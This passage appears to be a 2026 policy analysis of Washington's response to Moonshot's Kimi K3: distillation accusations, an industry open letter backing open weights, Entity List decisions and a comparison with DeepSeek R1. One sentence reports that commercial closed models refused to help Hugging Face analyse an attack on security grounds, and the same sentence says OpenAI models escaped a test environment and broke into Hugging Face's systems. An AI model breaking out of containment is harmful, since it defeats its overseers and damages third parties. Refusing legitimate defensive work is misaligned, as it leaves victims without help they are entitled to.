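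By July 2026 some of the opponents had left the government, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, so K3 was not the only reason the proposals came back. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, took the argument public on 19 July, writing on X that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months these laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not been part of any conversation with officials about a ban on Chinese open models.

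Serving officials focused on how Moonshot had made K3. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 and using Nvidia's banned GB300 chips. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a repost of a Next Web report, quotes him as saying it had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". If he was right, K3 has different implications for export controls from R1, which DeepSeek trained on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

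Kratsios also defended open models and ordinary distillation, so his position was a compromise between Sacks and the officials who wanted a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line, writing that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that stole American technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that on 23 July, during this debate, American and British government testers published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability, which they found to be well below that of other frontier models.

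### The open letter

On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared the company's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in his first post on X. Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had called R1 a Sputnik moment. The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from being locked into one supplier and help defenders find security flaws. They admitted that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

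The security argument had a recent example. That month OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own computers, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) recounts.

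Most of the signatories, including Nvidia and Microsoft, had something to gain. The list had grown to more than 200 names in a later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The names included DoorDash, a delivery company that sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and SpaceX, which bought the maker of Cursor, a coding tool with a model built on a version of Kimi.

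OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, although they mostly sell closed models. In March 2025 OpenAI had suggested that trusted countries might keep Chinese models out of their data centres. Its signature doesn't necessarily reverse that position, because the letter doesn't mention China, Moonshot or Kimi, and a company could sign it and still want limits on Chinese models. The letter also condemns "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which suited OpenAI. Signing was an easy way to answer Sacks's accusation, and Fortune (2026) asked whether the big companies' support was genuine.

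Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they improve, because developers can't withdraw or update them. As with chip controls, his safety argument aligned with Anthropic's commercial interest.

### What the government decided

On the day of the letter, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. By mid-October, the administration still hadn't listed a Chinese model developer over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Commerce added seven companies in late November, including Megaspeed, but none was a model laboratory.

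| Date in 2026 | Action | Effect on Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| August | White House framework for cooperating with developers before they release powerful models | None; the text leaves released open models alone |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accuse six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distillation | A warning, with no ban |
| 1 October | House members introduce the China FIREWALL Act | Would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them |
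| By mid-October | Senate committee passes a defence bill naming ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot | Would bar their models, and others derived from them, from Defense Department use |
| 19 November | Limits on renting chips abroad | Affects training, not the use of finished models |
| 20 November | Reuters reports talks on making companies disclose their use of Chinese models | No decision |

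Both bills were still proposals in mid-October. The Senate bill is much broader than the previous year's defence act, which automatically banned only AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer. The September advisory looks like a narrower version of the one officials dropped in 2025.

By late November, private companies could still use K3. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes the disclosure plan as a way to discourage Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger "industry or Beijing". Both motives are plausible, but the concern about Beijing is older. In June, a month before K3 and the letter, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the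 administration held off to avoid friction with China. Xi then made a state visit to Washington in September. The letter's signatories might therefore have got what they wanted even if they had not written it.

An Entity List designation might not have achieved much. The list mainly restricts what Americans can send to a company, and Zhipu was already on it when it released a new open-weight model in September. US government testers called that model the best yet at hacking, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China. The committees used it, more than K3, to argue that China was catching up in dangerous areas. They had begun their investigation in April, before K3's release, so K3 did not cause it.

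### Which patterns recurred

| Pattern | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia fell further than other chip shares | Yes | No |
| American laboratories released new models within two weeks | Yes, one of them long promised | Yes, with no known schedule |
| Companies used the release to argue for policies that suited them | Yes | Yes |
| US government testers published results | After eight months | After one week |
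| Washington tightened chip controls | After about three months | After about four months |
| Washington restricted private use of the model | No | Not by late November |

The political responses to the two releases were more alike than the market responses. Both times, some security officials wanted broad limits on Chinese models, and the administration tightened the rules on chips but let businesses keep using the models. This is some evidence that the outcome depends more on who holds power in Washington than on the details of a release, though largely the same administration was in power both times.

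The comparison doesn't establish that price made the difference for Nvidia, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. In 2026 chip shares were already falling, a war was under way, and investors could sell shares in two pure AI laboratories listed in Hong Kong.

The two cases are also not independent. Investors judged K3 after watching Nvidia's shares recover after R1, and officials responded to K3 with proposals they had drafted in 2025. A better test would be a third release that was as cheap relative to its rivals as R1 was, in a market that wasn't already falling. It still wouldn't be independent, because investors would remember the first two.
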